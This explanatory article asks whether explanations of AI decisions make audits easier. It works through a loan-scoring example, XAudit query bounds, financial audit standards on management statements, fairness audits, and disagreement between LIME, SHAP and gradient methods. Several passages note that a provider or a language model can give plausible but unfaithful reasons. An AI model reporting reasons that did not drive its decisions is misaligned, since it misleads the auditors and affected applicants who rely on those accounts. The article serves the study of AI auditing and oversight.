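# Do AI systems that explain their decisions make audits easier?

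## What an audit needs and what an explanation offers

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, what a scan shows or which applicant gets a university place. Many of these systems produce their outputs through calculations too large for anyone to follow, so researchers have built methods to explain them. An explanation is an account, in numbers, rules or words, of why a system gave a particular output. Much of this work is done in the hope that explanations will make AI systems easier to audit and the organisations that run them easier to hold to account. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) set out this hope early and carefully in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, written on behalf of a working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard.

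### Audits and their parties

Financial audits are the familiar kind. American law requires independent accountants to audit every public company's financial statements each year. The accountants check a selection of items, which the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) describes as examining the evidence "on a test basis", and then give a written opinion.

In an audit of an AI system, someone independent of the provider, the party that runs the system, tests against evidence whether the system has a stated property. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a simple version. The provider keeps its model confidential. The auditor sends one input, called a query, and the provider returns the model's output with an explanation of a kind both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor then either sends another query or stops and decides whether the model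 has the property. The paper measures the effort of an audit by the number of queries, and it assumes that the provider answers truthfully.

Queries can settle only testable properties, which are those that must hold to the same degree in any two models that give the same output on every possible input. An auditor can use queries to find out whether a bank's software reacts to an applicant's address. But the auditor has to ask for documents to find out whether the bank had permission to use the records on which it trained the software, since two models with identical behaviour could have different histories.

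Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the person whose loan or diagnosis is at stake the "decision subject". They point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the party supplying the explanation is typically the one that built the system. A company that makes diagnostic software may want the same thing as the doctors who use it, but a bank and an applicant it has turned down have opposing interests.

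### A loan model and three questions about it

Suppose that a bank scores applicants by this formula and approves those who score above zero:

score = 2 × income − 2 × debt + 1 × postcode − 1

The inputs are standardised, so 0 is the average among applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. "Postcode" is the bank's rating of the applicant's neighbourhood. An applicant with average income, debt one standard deviation above average and an average neighbourhood has the inputs (0, 1, 0). Her score is 0 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −3, and the bank refuses her.

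An auditor might ask whether the model has some property across all its cases, such as whether the neighbourhood rating ever changes a decision. Yadav and colleagues call an input sensitive if changing it alone can change the output. To prove this, an auditor needs only one pair of applications that differ in that input alone and get different answers. Such a pair is hard to find by varying the rating of the applicant at (0, 1, 0), because it would have to rise above 3, an extreme value, before the bank approved her. An applicant at (0.4, 0, 0) scores −0.2 and is refused, but the same applicant with a rating of 1 scores 0.8 and gets the loan, which proves that the rating can change a decision. To find out how often it does, and whether it disadvantages one ethnic group more than another, the auditor needs many applications and some knowledge of who lives where. Doshi-Velez and colleagues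 concede that some kinds of discrimination may show up only in aggregate.

A different question is why the bank refused the woman at (0, 1, 0), and the formula gives a short answer. An average applicant already scores −1, and her debt took two points off that.

The explanation can describe the calculation accurately even if refusing her was a mistake. She might have repaid every instalment if she had been given the loan. Or a credit bureau might have recorded someone else's debt under her name, in which case "the debt took off two points" would still be a true account of the calculation.

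Most explanation methods describe one decision at a time because, as Bordt and colleagues note, there is no general way to summarise everything a complex model does. Auditors more often have to report on the model's behaviour as a whole.

### Kinds of explanation

A provider can offer an explanation in three ways. It can use an interpretable model, one simple enough that its own workings can serve as the explanation. It can use any model and then compute an explanation with a separate method, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Or it can use a language model, which can write out reasons in prose. The table shows how the main kinds of explanation would read in a loan case. All but the decision path refer to the applicant at (0, 1, 0).

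| Kind | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The model's own workings | The scoring formula itself |
| Feature attribution | A number for each input's share in the output | Compared with an average applicant: income 0, debt −2, postcode 0 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the input that would have changed the decision | With income more than 1.5 standard deviations above average, and all else equal, she would have got the loan |
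| Rule, or "anchor" | A region around the case in which the decision stays the same | The bank refuses everyone with income and postcode at or below average and debt at 1 or more |
| Decision path | The branches that a decision tree followed | Income below 30,000, then debt above 10,000, then refusal |
| Self-explanation | A language model's account, in words, of its own decision | "I recommended refusal because the applicant's debt is high" |
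| Reasoning trace | The text a language model writes on the way to its answer | "Income is average. Debt is well above average, which suggests..." |

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced the output. They require it to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out alike. As an example of the first, a family court may have to show that it considered the child's interests. As an example of the third, a bank may properly take income into account, but it should not rely on income heavily for one customer and lightly for a similar one.

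All of these answers use terms that somebody chose beforehand, which matters for audits of discrimination. The loan formula has no input for race, so an attribution over its inputs can never include race. Yet a home postcode may act as a proxy for race, as in an example from Yadav and colleagues. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude from cases like this that, to find out whether a system has rebuilt a protected characteristic from other data, somebody must collect that characteristic and test for it, under rules that forbid any other use.

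### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can easily be one without the other. If the bank told the applicant at (0, 1, 0) that it refused her because she had been in her job for only a few months, the explanation would be plausible, because lenders do care about such things, but unfaithful, because the formula has no input for time in a job. An explanation that cited her debt would be both faithful and plausible. If the bank told another applicant that the neighbourhood rating had decided the outcome, the explanation might be faithful but strike him as absurd or outrageous.

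A survey of readers can measure whether an explanation is plausible, but only evidence about the model can establish whether it is faithful. To check faithfulness, Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the explanation as a small rule that makes its own predictions. For an input x, the system outputs ŷ and the rule outputs ỹ. The explanation is locally faithful if ỹ and ŷ agree at x and still agree when x changes a little. The rule drawn from the letter about the job predicts that a longer time in the job would bring approval. When the auditor resubmits the application with ten more years of employment, the score stays at −3, so the prediction is wrong.

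This check only requires an explanation to hold locally, for similar cases. In the group's own example, the reasons for a frail, elderly patient's treatment should carry over to another elderly patient who is slightly less frail, but nobody expects them to carry over to a young patient with cancer. So an explanation can pass the check and still give an auditor little information about applicants very different from the one it describes.

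Human decision-makers also do badly by this standard. The group cites psychological research showing that people are often wrong about why they did what they did. It expected AI systems to do better because designers can have them store inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly. That expectation was reasonable for scoring software in 2017, but it does not automatically apply to a language model that writes out its reasons. The reasons it writes may not be what drove the decision, even if the text is stored exactly.

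### The argument for explanations, step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for explanations as an aid to audits looks like this:

1. The system states its reasons.
2. The statement is faithful.
3. The auditor can check it.
4. The auditor acts on it.
5. So the auditor finds faults sooner, or at lower cost.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues were optimistic that AI systems can give reasons for their decisions. They argued that explanation is distinct from transparency. A court needs to know how certain factors affected the outcome, and probing the system from outside can show that without exposing trade secrets. The court does not need to follow the flow of bits through a program, just as it does not need to follow the signals through a witness's neurons. But while a doctor who never wrote down her reasons can still give them when a patient sues, an AI system must have the storage,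 and the list of terms it will explain itself in, built in from the start. If a dispute depends on a factor that nobody measured, the system cannot supply it afterwards without new data.

They address faithfulness and checking by comparing ŷ with ỹ. Anyone with access can repeat this comparison over many cases to measure how often an explanation method is faithful and identify the cases where it is not. They suggested that a regulator could then require explanations only for a certain proportion of decisions or in certain contexts.

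The technical literature gives too little attention to acting on explanations. The group believes society demands reasons only when a decision affects someone else, there is some reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be useful. A casino has no claim to know why a gambler bet on red, because it could do nothing with the answer. Giving reasons also takes time and effort. A doctor who justified every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. The group therefore recommended holding AI systems, for now, to roughly the standard of explanation that the law already sets for people.

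Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion, which compares audits with explanations to audits without them. An auditor without explanations can still send queries and look at the decisions. The group itself proposes submitting the same loan application again with only the race changed, to learn whether race played an improper part in the decision. An auditor who does this gets her answer from the decisions alone and doesn't need a statement from the bank. An explanation makes her audit easier only if it saves her some of those queries or points to a factor she would not have thought to vary, and if the work saved exceeds the work of checking that the explanation is faithful.

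Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two alternatives, statistical evidence (such as approval rates for men and women with other factors held constant) and mathematical guarantees like those that make people trust encryption. Guarantees are the best of the three when a problem can be stated exactly, which is rare. Statistics suit questions about all cases but cannot be used to assign blame for a particular one. They consider explanation most useful when nobody can fully specify the goal in advance and the inputs may be wrong.

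### How financial auditors treat a company's own statements

An explanation from the provider is a statement by the party under audit, and accountants have detailed rules for such statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American public companies. Auditors ask a company's staff for information, but *AS 1105*, the PCAOB standard on audit evidence, states, "Inquiry of company personnel, by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptable level, or to support the conclusion that one of the company's controls works.

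The international rule concerns written representations, the letters in which managers confirm matters to the auditor. Under the British version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), these letters "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own" about any of the matters they deal with. The Australian version, the AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2009), has the same wording. The current British edition is *ISA (UK) 580* (2025).

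Both rules give the company's word some weight as evidence. Under ISA 580, the letters are necessary evidence because only management can confirm some things, such as whether it has handed over all the relevant information. The auditor also learns something if management refuses to sign. An AI system's stated reasons are most like managers' stated intentions, which can determine how a company may value an investment. The AUASB text suggests that the auditor consider whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past, why it made its choice, whether it is able to do what it describes, and whether any other audit evidence conflicts with the stated intention.

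Under ISA 580, even reliable representations from management do not affect the nature or extent of the other evidence an auditor gathers, so a truthful statement saves no work. People who argue that explanations make audits easier are therefore claiming more for them than accountants allow for a signed letter from a chief executive. They may still be right, because an auditor can test a statement about a formula with a handful of queries but has no such test for a manager's state of mind. Any work saved would then come from testing the explanation.

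AS 1105 also treats evidence as more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source rather than the company's own files. More evidence of the same kind cannot make up for poor quality, so ten thousand explanations from one doubtful method are no more reliable than ten. The standard's procedures include reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a step that the company's staff carried out. For the loan model, she would run the formula herself on a sample of real applications. Querying the model through the bank's own interface is a weaker substitute, because she has to trust that the interface uses the same model that scores customers.

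The parallel with the representation letter is imperfect because a program that computes attributions can't be held responsible for its output. ISA 580 requires the auditor to request the letter from managers with appropriate responsibilities and knowledge of the matter, who can answer for what they sign. The program's output is closer to what AS 1105 calls information produced by the company, such as a sales ledger. The auditor has to test whether that information is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that it is. The equivalent of the letter would be the bank's signed assurance that its explanation method reports the real grounds for its decisions.

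If a written representation conflicts with other evidence and the auditor cannot resolve the conflict, ISA 580 requires her to reconsider management's competence and integrity, and the reliability of the audit evidence in general. If her doubts about management's integrity are serious enough to make the core representations unreliable, she must decline to give an opinion. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the IAASB, the board that issues the international standards, would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable enough to use. The proposal is open for comment until 15 December 2026.

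## How explanations can reduce the work of an audit

Yadav and colleagues calculated how many queries an auditor can save with different kinds of explanation. For a simple scoring formula, one kind reduces the audit to a single query, while another may save none.

### Queries, answers and when to stop

The auditor in their framework can't see the provider's model, but she knows which family it belongs to, such as linear formulas like the bank's or decision trees. She has to determine only whether a chosen input, such as the neighbourhood rating, can change the decision.

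Yadav and colleagues consider all pairs of applications that differ only in that rating. They call a pair responsive if the model decides the two applications differently, and they score the model by the share of these pairs that are responsive. The auditor chooses two tolerances in advance, ε, a share of responsive pairs small enough to overlook, and δ, the risk she accepts of missing a larger share. She must always answer "no" if the score is zero, and she must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if it is above ε. The definition guarantees nothing for scores between zero and ε.

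Yadav and colleagues also give a general method for choosing queries and deciding when to stop. The auditor keeps track of every model in the family that fits all the answers so far. She picks the query whose least helpful answer would still eliminate the most candidates. She stops once the audit result would be the same for every remaining candidate, even if she can't tell which one is the bank's. For example, if a thousand candidate formulas have shrunk to twenty, and the neighbourhood rating matters in all twenty, she can conclude that it matters in the bank's formula. Any procedure that can reconstruct a model in a certain number of queries can therefore audit it in the same number, and the auditor can often stop sooner. Explanations help when they eliminate candidates that the decision alone would not.

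### The cost without explanations

An auditor who gets no explanations, and knows nothing about the family, can submit random pairs until she finds a responsive one. If more than a share ε of all pairs are responsive, the chance that n random pairs all miss is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. That chance drops to δ when n is about

(1/ε) × ln(1/δ).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 100 × 3, or about 300 pairs. Each pair takes two queries, so the audit takes about 600 queries. To catch an input that matters in only one pair in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 pairs. She has to test all the pairs only when the answer is "no", because a single responsive pair ends the audit.

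### One counterfactual from the bank

Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is enough to audit a linear model if the provider returns an exact counterfactual, which they define as the nearest input, in straight-line distance, that gets the other decision. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary is at right angles to the boundary, and the model's weights give that direction. The counterfactual therefore changes every input with a nonzero weight and leaves the rest alone, so the auditor only has to check whether the neighbourhood rating has changed.

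The bank's loan formula is an invented example and doesn't appear in their paper, but their result applies to it. The weights are w = (2, −2, 1) for income, debt and postcode, the constant is −1, and the refused applicant at x = (0, 1, 0) scores −3. The squared length of w is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, so the nearest point on the boundary is

(0, 1, 0) + (3/9) × (2, −2, 1) = (2/3, 1/3, 1/3).

The score at that point is 4/3 − 2/3 + 1/3 − 1 = 0, which is the threshold for approval, so any further step in the same direction brings approval. The neighbourhood rating has changed from 0 to 1/3, so the auditor knows that the model uses it. If the auditor had varied only this applicant's rating, the decision would not have changed until the rating rose above 3.

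The bank's reply also reveals its whole approval rule, which is much more than the auditor asked for. The direction of the change gives the weights in the ratio 2 : −2 : 1, and the end point shows where the boundary lies. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient auditor has to extract at least part of a model that the provider wants to keep confidential. They suggest a possible solution in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it.

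Now suppose that the bank allows its explanations to change only income and debt, on the reasonable ground that applicants can't easily move house. The weights that count are now 2 and −2, with a squared length of 8, and the nearest boundary point is

(0, 1, 0) + (3/8) × (2, −2, 0) = (3/4, 1/4, 0).

This explanation is true, and the applicant may find it more useful than the other one. But it doesn't mention the postcode, so an auditor who applied the one-query test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores neighbourhoods.

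The same thing can happen even if any input may change, when the bank measures distance by adding up the changes to each input. One unit of income or debt moves the score twice as far as one unit of postcode, so the smallest change that leads to approval is 1.5 in income or debt, and the postcode doesn't change. To rely on the theorem, the auditor has to settle in advance which inputs may change and how the bank measures distance.

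### Rules and decision paths

An anchor gives the auditor the decision for every applicant in a region without further queries. A region might be everyone with income and postcode at or below average and debt at 1 or more. Yadav and colleagues feed points from the region into an algorithm that estimates the weights of a linear model.

These extra decisions may be useless to the auditor. The anchor above also holds for a formula without the postcode, 2 × income − 2 × debt − 1, so it can't help tell the two formulas apart. Yadav and colleagues' worst case is a model whose boundary passes through the origin and an anchor whose points all lie on a ray from the origin through the applicant. Multiplying all of the applicant's figures by the same positive number never changes such a model's decision, so the anchor rules out only candidates that the applicant's own decision had already ruled out.

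With anchors like that, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs times log(1/ε), as it does for a good algorithm that uses no explanations. This is still far better than random pairs when ε is small, because the auditor knows that the model is linear. Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 multiplies the number of random pairs by a hundred but only doubles log(1/ε).

Ordinary anchors did better in experiments. Yadav and colleagues trained linear models on three public datasets and gave the auditor up to 30 extra points from a box around each query. On the Adult data, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, the auditor estimated the model's weights more accurately with anchors than without them, using less than half as many queries.

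With a decision tree, the auditor submits an application and reads the path it took. If the input she is interested in appears on that path, she answers "yes". Otherwise, she picks a split on the path, changes the application to take the other branch, and submits it again. She skips applications that would follow a path she has already seen. In the worst case, she has to explore the whole tree, which takes at most about one query per node.

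On average it took far fewer. The table shows eight of the ten trees that Yadav and colleagues tested, with averages over 1,000 runs. The audited input was sex in the Adult and credit data, and the type of wilderness area in Covertype, a forest dataset.

| Data | Depth of tree | Nodes | Queries with decision paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
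| Adult | 12 | 552 | 9 | 299 |
| Adult | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype | 7 | 119 | 2 | 17 |
| Covertype | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 12 | 629 | 36 | 276 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These reductions are large, up to about 33-fold, but every tree in the experiment used the input under audit. The figures therefore measure how quickly an auditor can catch a model that uses sex, not how quickly she can clear one that doesn't. To clear a tree for certain, she has to see every path, and a tree has about half as many paths as nodes. For a tree as large as the deepest credit tree, that would take about 515 queries, not many fewer than the 600 for random pairs at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. She would then have a definite answer, whereas random pairs leave a 5% risk of missing an input that matters in just over one pair in a hundred.

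The two methods also stop on slightly different evidence. Random testing has to find two people whom the model treats differently. The path method stops as soon as sex appears on a path, which Yadav and colleagues count as proof of sensitivity. However, this proves only that the tree split on sex, since both branches can still lead to the same decision.

### What the savings depend on

All these results assume that the provider answers truthfully about the model it really uses. If the auditor can't trust the explanations, checking them may require what *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* calls a "potentially exorbitant number of queries".

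They also assume that the auditor knows the model's family, and the one-query test fails without that knowledge. In a decision tree, the nearest change that reverses a decision may cross only one split, such as debt above 10,000. The counterfactual would then include only debt, even if the tree uses the postcode on other branches. If the boundary is curved or broken, a counterfactual describes only the part closest to the applicant, and an input that has no effect there may determine decisions elsewhere.

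Finally, the explanations must be exact. Yadav and colleagues leave audits with approximate or incorrect explanations as a major question for future research. A bank that uses a linear formula or a small tree can meet all these conditions, but it could also show the auditor the formula or tree, and then she would need no queries. The savings therefore matter most when the model is simple and the provider won't reveal it.

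### Fairness audits that need only decisions

Much research on auditing concerns demographic parity, which a lender satisfies if it approves the same share of applicants from each group. This depends only on the decisions, so an auditor can submit applications from a sample of each group and compare the approval rates. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 770 applicants from each group are enough to measure the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 4,800 to measure it to within two. These numbers are the same whether the model is a three-line formula or a huge neural network. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, contrast this with audits that first reconstruct the model, which take more work when the model is more complex.

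For such a comparison, the auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, and her sample has to resemble the people the system judges. Outside auditors are unlikely to know the distribution of the provider's training data, according to *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing with privacy protection. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) say that restrictions on access often force independent auditors to rely on limited, low-quality data. Explanations of individual decisions do not supply the missing data.

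Auditors can also reduce the number of queries by choosing them well, without using explanations. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for systems that give scores, such as filters that rate how toxic a comment is. The audit estimates how much two groups differ in how often the system ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. After each batch of queries, the method trains two small language models to reproduce all the scores received so far. It also trains one model to make the difference between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true difference should lie between these two values, and the next batch consists of the comments on which the models disagree most.

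Hartmann and colleagues first audited a filter that they had deliberately made biased. Their method brought the average error below 0.02 with 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. They then audited how well GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model from OpenAI, guessed men's and women's occupations from short biographies. Here their method needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. With a looser error target of 0.05, the gap narrowed to 148 queries against 212, and for the first 100 queries or so their method did worse than sampling. The auditor must also have the correct answer and the group for every item, and retraining the method's two models after each batch takes a lot of computing time, which the query counts don't include. Hartmann and colleagues admit that this computing time is a problem for the poorly funded auditors they want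 to help.

The 41-fold saving on the biased filter is as impressive as anything in the decision tree experiments, and it involved no explanations. The figures measure different properties, so they can't show which approach is better. But they do show that random testing is a weak baseline, and it is the only one Yadav and colleagues used for decision paths. They compared anchors with the same well-designed algorithm running without anchors, and the saving on the Adult data was a little more than half. That is probably a better guide to what explanations add for an auditor who already chooses her queries carefully.

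Decisions alone can even show where a disparity is largest. Ajarra and Basu propose that the auditor submit applicants in pairs, one from each group, and that the bank reveal only the difference between the two decisions: 1 if it approves only the applicant from the first group, −1 if it approves only the one from the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average over many pairs is the gap in approval rates. The auditor can sort the pairs by income or age to see where the gap is widest. Ajarra and Basu warn that this doesn't measure how much the model relies on income or age, or prove that either causes the gap.

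This design also protects the bank's secrets far better than the counterfactual did. Ajarra and Basu prove that finding a small set of such pairs that would identify the model is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does this efficiently in every case. An auditor who only wants to know approval rates has little reason to ask for an explanation that would reveal the formula.

### Comparing explanations across groups

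Some researchers argue that explanations can reveal unfairness that approval rates hide. In *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), the auditor collects Shapley values for every applicant, which explain a score by dividing it among the inputs. She then trains a simple second model, called an inspector, to predict each applicant's group from these values alone. If the inspector does no better than chance, the audited model passes the paper's test of "equal treatment". Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as showing that explanations "lead to more sensitive audits than using labels".

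The test is more sensitive because it checks a stricter property. An applicant's attributions add up to her score, apart from a constant, so if the attributions have the same distribution in both groups, the scores must too. But the scores can have the same distribution even when the attributions don't, because, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains, differences in the attributions can cancel out in the total.

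For example, suppose two groups are alike except that each person in group A has income and debt that are both half a standard deviation higher than those of a counterpart in group B. In the loan formula, the extra income adds one point to the score and the extra debt subtracts one, so both groups have the same scores and approval rate. The bank satisfies demographic parity, but it fails the test of equal treatment because the attributions for income and debt differ between the groups.

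It is far from clear that this bank has done anything wrong, since it applied one formula to everybody and the groups do differ in what they earn and owe. The test would give the same result if a bonus for something else cancelled out a penalty on the neighbourhoods where group A lives, and an auditor would want to know about that. Failing the test is therefore a reason to look further, and the auditor still has to judge whether the difference is acceptable.

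She could also compare the groups' applications without using explanations, but that would raise false alarms about differences that don't affect the model's decisions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* tests this on artificial data in which one input is related to group membership. When the outcome the model learned to predict didn't depend on that input, an inspector given the raw inputs still reported unfairness, while one given attributions stayed close to chance. When the outcome did depend on it, the inspector given attributions detected the unfairness.

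The attributions also help locate the source of a difference, which an approval rate can't do. In an experiment on American census data, the inspector compared racial groups in a model that predicted income. Education stood out as a strong proxy for race, and weekly working hours mattered less. With only the predictions, an auditor might have found a gap between the groups but would have had to test the inputs one by one to find its cause.

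To use the method, an auditor needs attributions for a large sample of people, along with each person's group. The results also depend on the quality of the attributions. *Beyond Demographic Parity* gives mathematical guarantees for exact Shapley values and notes that the approximations computed in practice may differ from the exact values.

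## How explanations of scoring models are computed and why they disagree

Shapley values are one kind of feature attribution, and a provider that used another method could report quite different numbers for the same applicant. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, can explain any model that accepts queries.

### LIME: a simple formula fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the fact that a complicated model may behave much like a simple formula in the close surroundings of a single case. The software works in four steps:

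1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or shifting the figures in a loan application.
2. It sends every copy to the model and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a linear formula with a limited number of inputs to the weighted results, and reports the coefficients.

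The bank's loan formula is linear, so LIME would return coefficients close to 2, −2 and 1 for every applicant's score. It may return different coefficients if the provider applies it to the decision instead. The nearest approved application to the refused woman at (0, 1, 0) is one unit away in straight-line distance. If all the copies lie closer than that, the bank refuses every one of them and all three coefficients are zero, which would suggest that nothing about her affected the decision.

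Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear formula will be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained. The software can measure how well its formula reproduces the model's outputs on the altered copies, so an auditor can ask for that figure along with the coefficients.

### SHAP: an average over orders

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It takes the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score, and divides it among the inputs. Imagine starting with a baseline applicant and replacing her figures with the real applicant's, one at a time, while noting how the score changes. The change at each step can depend on which figures came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For input i, the result is

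φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. f(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one input, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

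The Shapley value formula comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that add up contributions, only this one has three properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and if an input's effect is at least as large in one model as in another, its contribution is at least as large too.

Suppose the bank deducted two more points from anyone who had both high debt and a poorly rated neighbourhood. When SHAP compares such an applicant with one who has neither, it attributes the whole deduction to whichever input it adds second. Each input is second in half of the orders, so SHAP's average attributes one point to each. But an applicant who improved either one would regain both points, so the SHAP value is an input's fair share of the deduction, not the number of points the applicant would gain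 by improving it.

The number of sets doubles with each input, from 128 for seven inputs to more than a million for twenty. For models with many inputs, the software therefore uses only a sample of the sets, so its results are estimates. It must also fill in values for the inputs outside S, which it can draw from a reference group as if all inputs were independent, or only from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs in S. Under the second approach, an input that the model never uses can get a large attribution, according to work cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). An auditor might then accuse a bank of using an input that is only correlated with one it does use.

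### The choice of baseline

In a linear formula, the order makes no difference, and each contribution is weight × (value − baseline). The table shows the refused applicant's contributions with two baselines. The average approved applicant is assumed to have income and a neighbourhood rating one standard deviation above average, and debt half a standard deviation below average.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Postcode | Her score |
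|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (0, 0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Average approved applicant (1, −0.5, 1) | 3 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Both rows are correct, and each adds up to her score of −3. In the first, only her debt counted against her, while in the second her neighbourhood also lowered her score by a point. An auditor looking for an effect of postcode might stop looking after seeing the first row, even though the bank used the same formula for both.

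To explain why an applicant scored lower than most people, it is sensible to use the average applicant as the baseline, or the average approved applicant if the question is why she fell short of those who got loans. Bordt and colleagues show how much this choice can change an explanation, using an artificial example with two population groups. They computed SHAP values for one member of a group, first with only that group as the reference and then with everyone, and the attribution moved almost completely from one input to the other.

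### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They expected the methods to agree on which inputs were most important, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, but they didn't expect the numbers to match.

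Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position on both lists. The methods disagreed less about a model that predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs still ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or single pixels. LIME and SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two other methods that ranked single pixels showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

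Some of this disagreement occurs because the methods measure different things. Four of the six use gradients, the slopes that show how fast the output changes with each input. Two of these, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, agreed closely with each other on the tabular data. So did the other two, which multiply a slope by the input's value or by its distance from a baseline. The two pairs consistently disagreed strongly with each other. The loan formula would give the same pattern. Its slopes are 2, −2 and 1 for every applicant, but multiplying them by the refused applicant's figures gives 0, −2 and 0. Neither answer is wrong, but a reader shown only a bar chart labelled "importance" can't tell which quantity it shows.

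Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 people from universities and companies. When participants saw a disagreement, they picked SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the method that multiplies gradient by input in 7%. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, how recent it was, and whether the result matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition is particularly bad practice for an auditor, because it selects explanations that seem plausible, which may not be faithful.

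Explanations can also differ because the models do. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same diabetes data. The two models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even when they made the same prediction for a patient. A provider that replaces a model with an equally accurate one may therefore change the reasons it gives without changing many decisions.

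*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This could spare users some confusion. It would also make agreement between methods weaker evidence, since the developer would have trained the model to produce it.

### Why an exact attribution can still mislead

Auditors usually want to know what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complex models, auditors cannot reliably learn this from SHAP values or from any other method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. It is linear if it credits each input with only that input's own effect when the model is a sum of separate effects. Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes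 along a path from the baseline to the case, is also complete and linear.

Suppose two models use only income, and both give a score of 0 at the baseline income of 0 and a score of 2 at the applicant's income of 1. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income, even beyond the applicant's income. In the second, it rises to 3 at an income of 0.5 and then falls, passing through 2 at the applicant's income. SHAP gives income a contribution of 2 in both models, even though a small increase in income would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

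The theorem generalises this to any family of models flexible enough to bend this way, including ordinary neural networks. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, some model in the family has both. So if an auditor judges by the attribution alone, the detection rate she can guarantee is no higher than her worst-case false alarm rate, and she could do as well by guessing at random. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is why SHAP works so well on the loan formula.

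This is a worst-case result and might not hold for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. They found the true answers by varying the input directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks but no better on images, and there was no way to know beforehand which would work.

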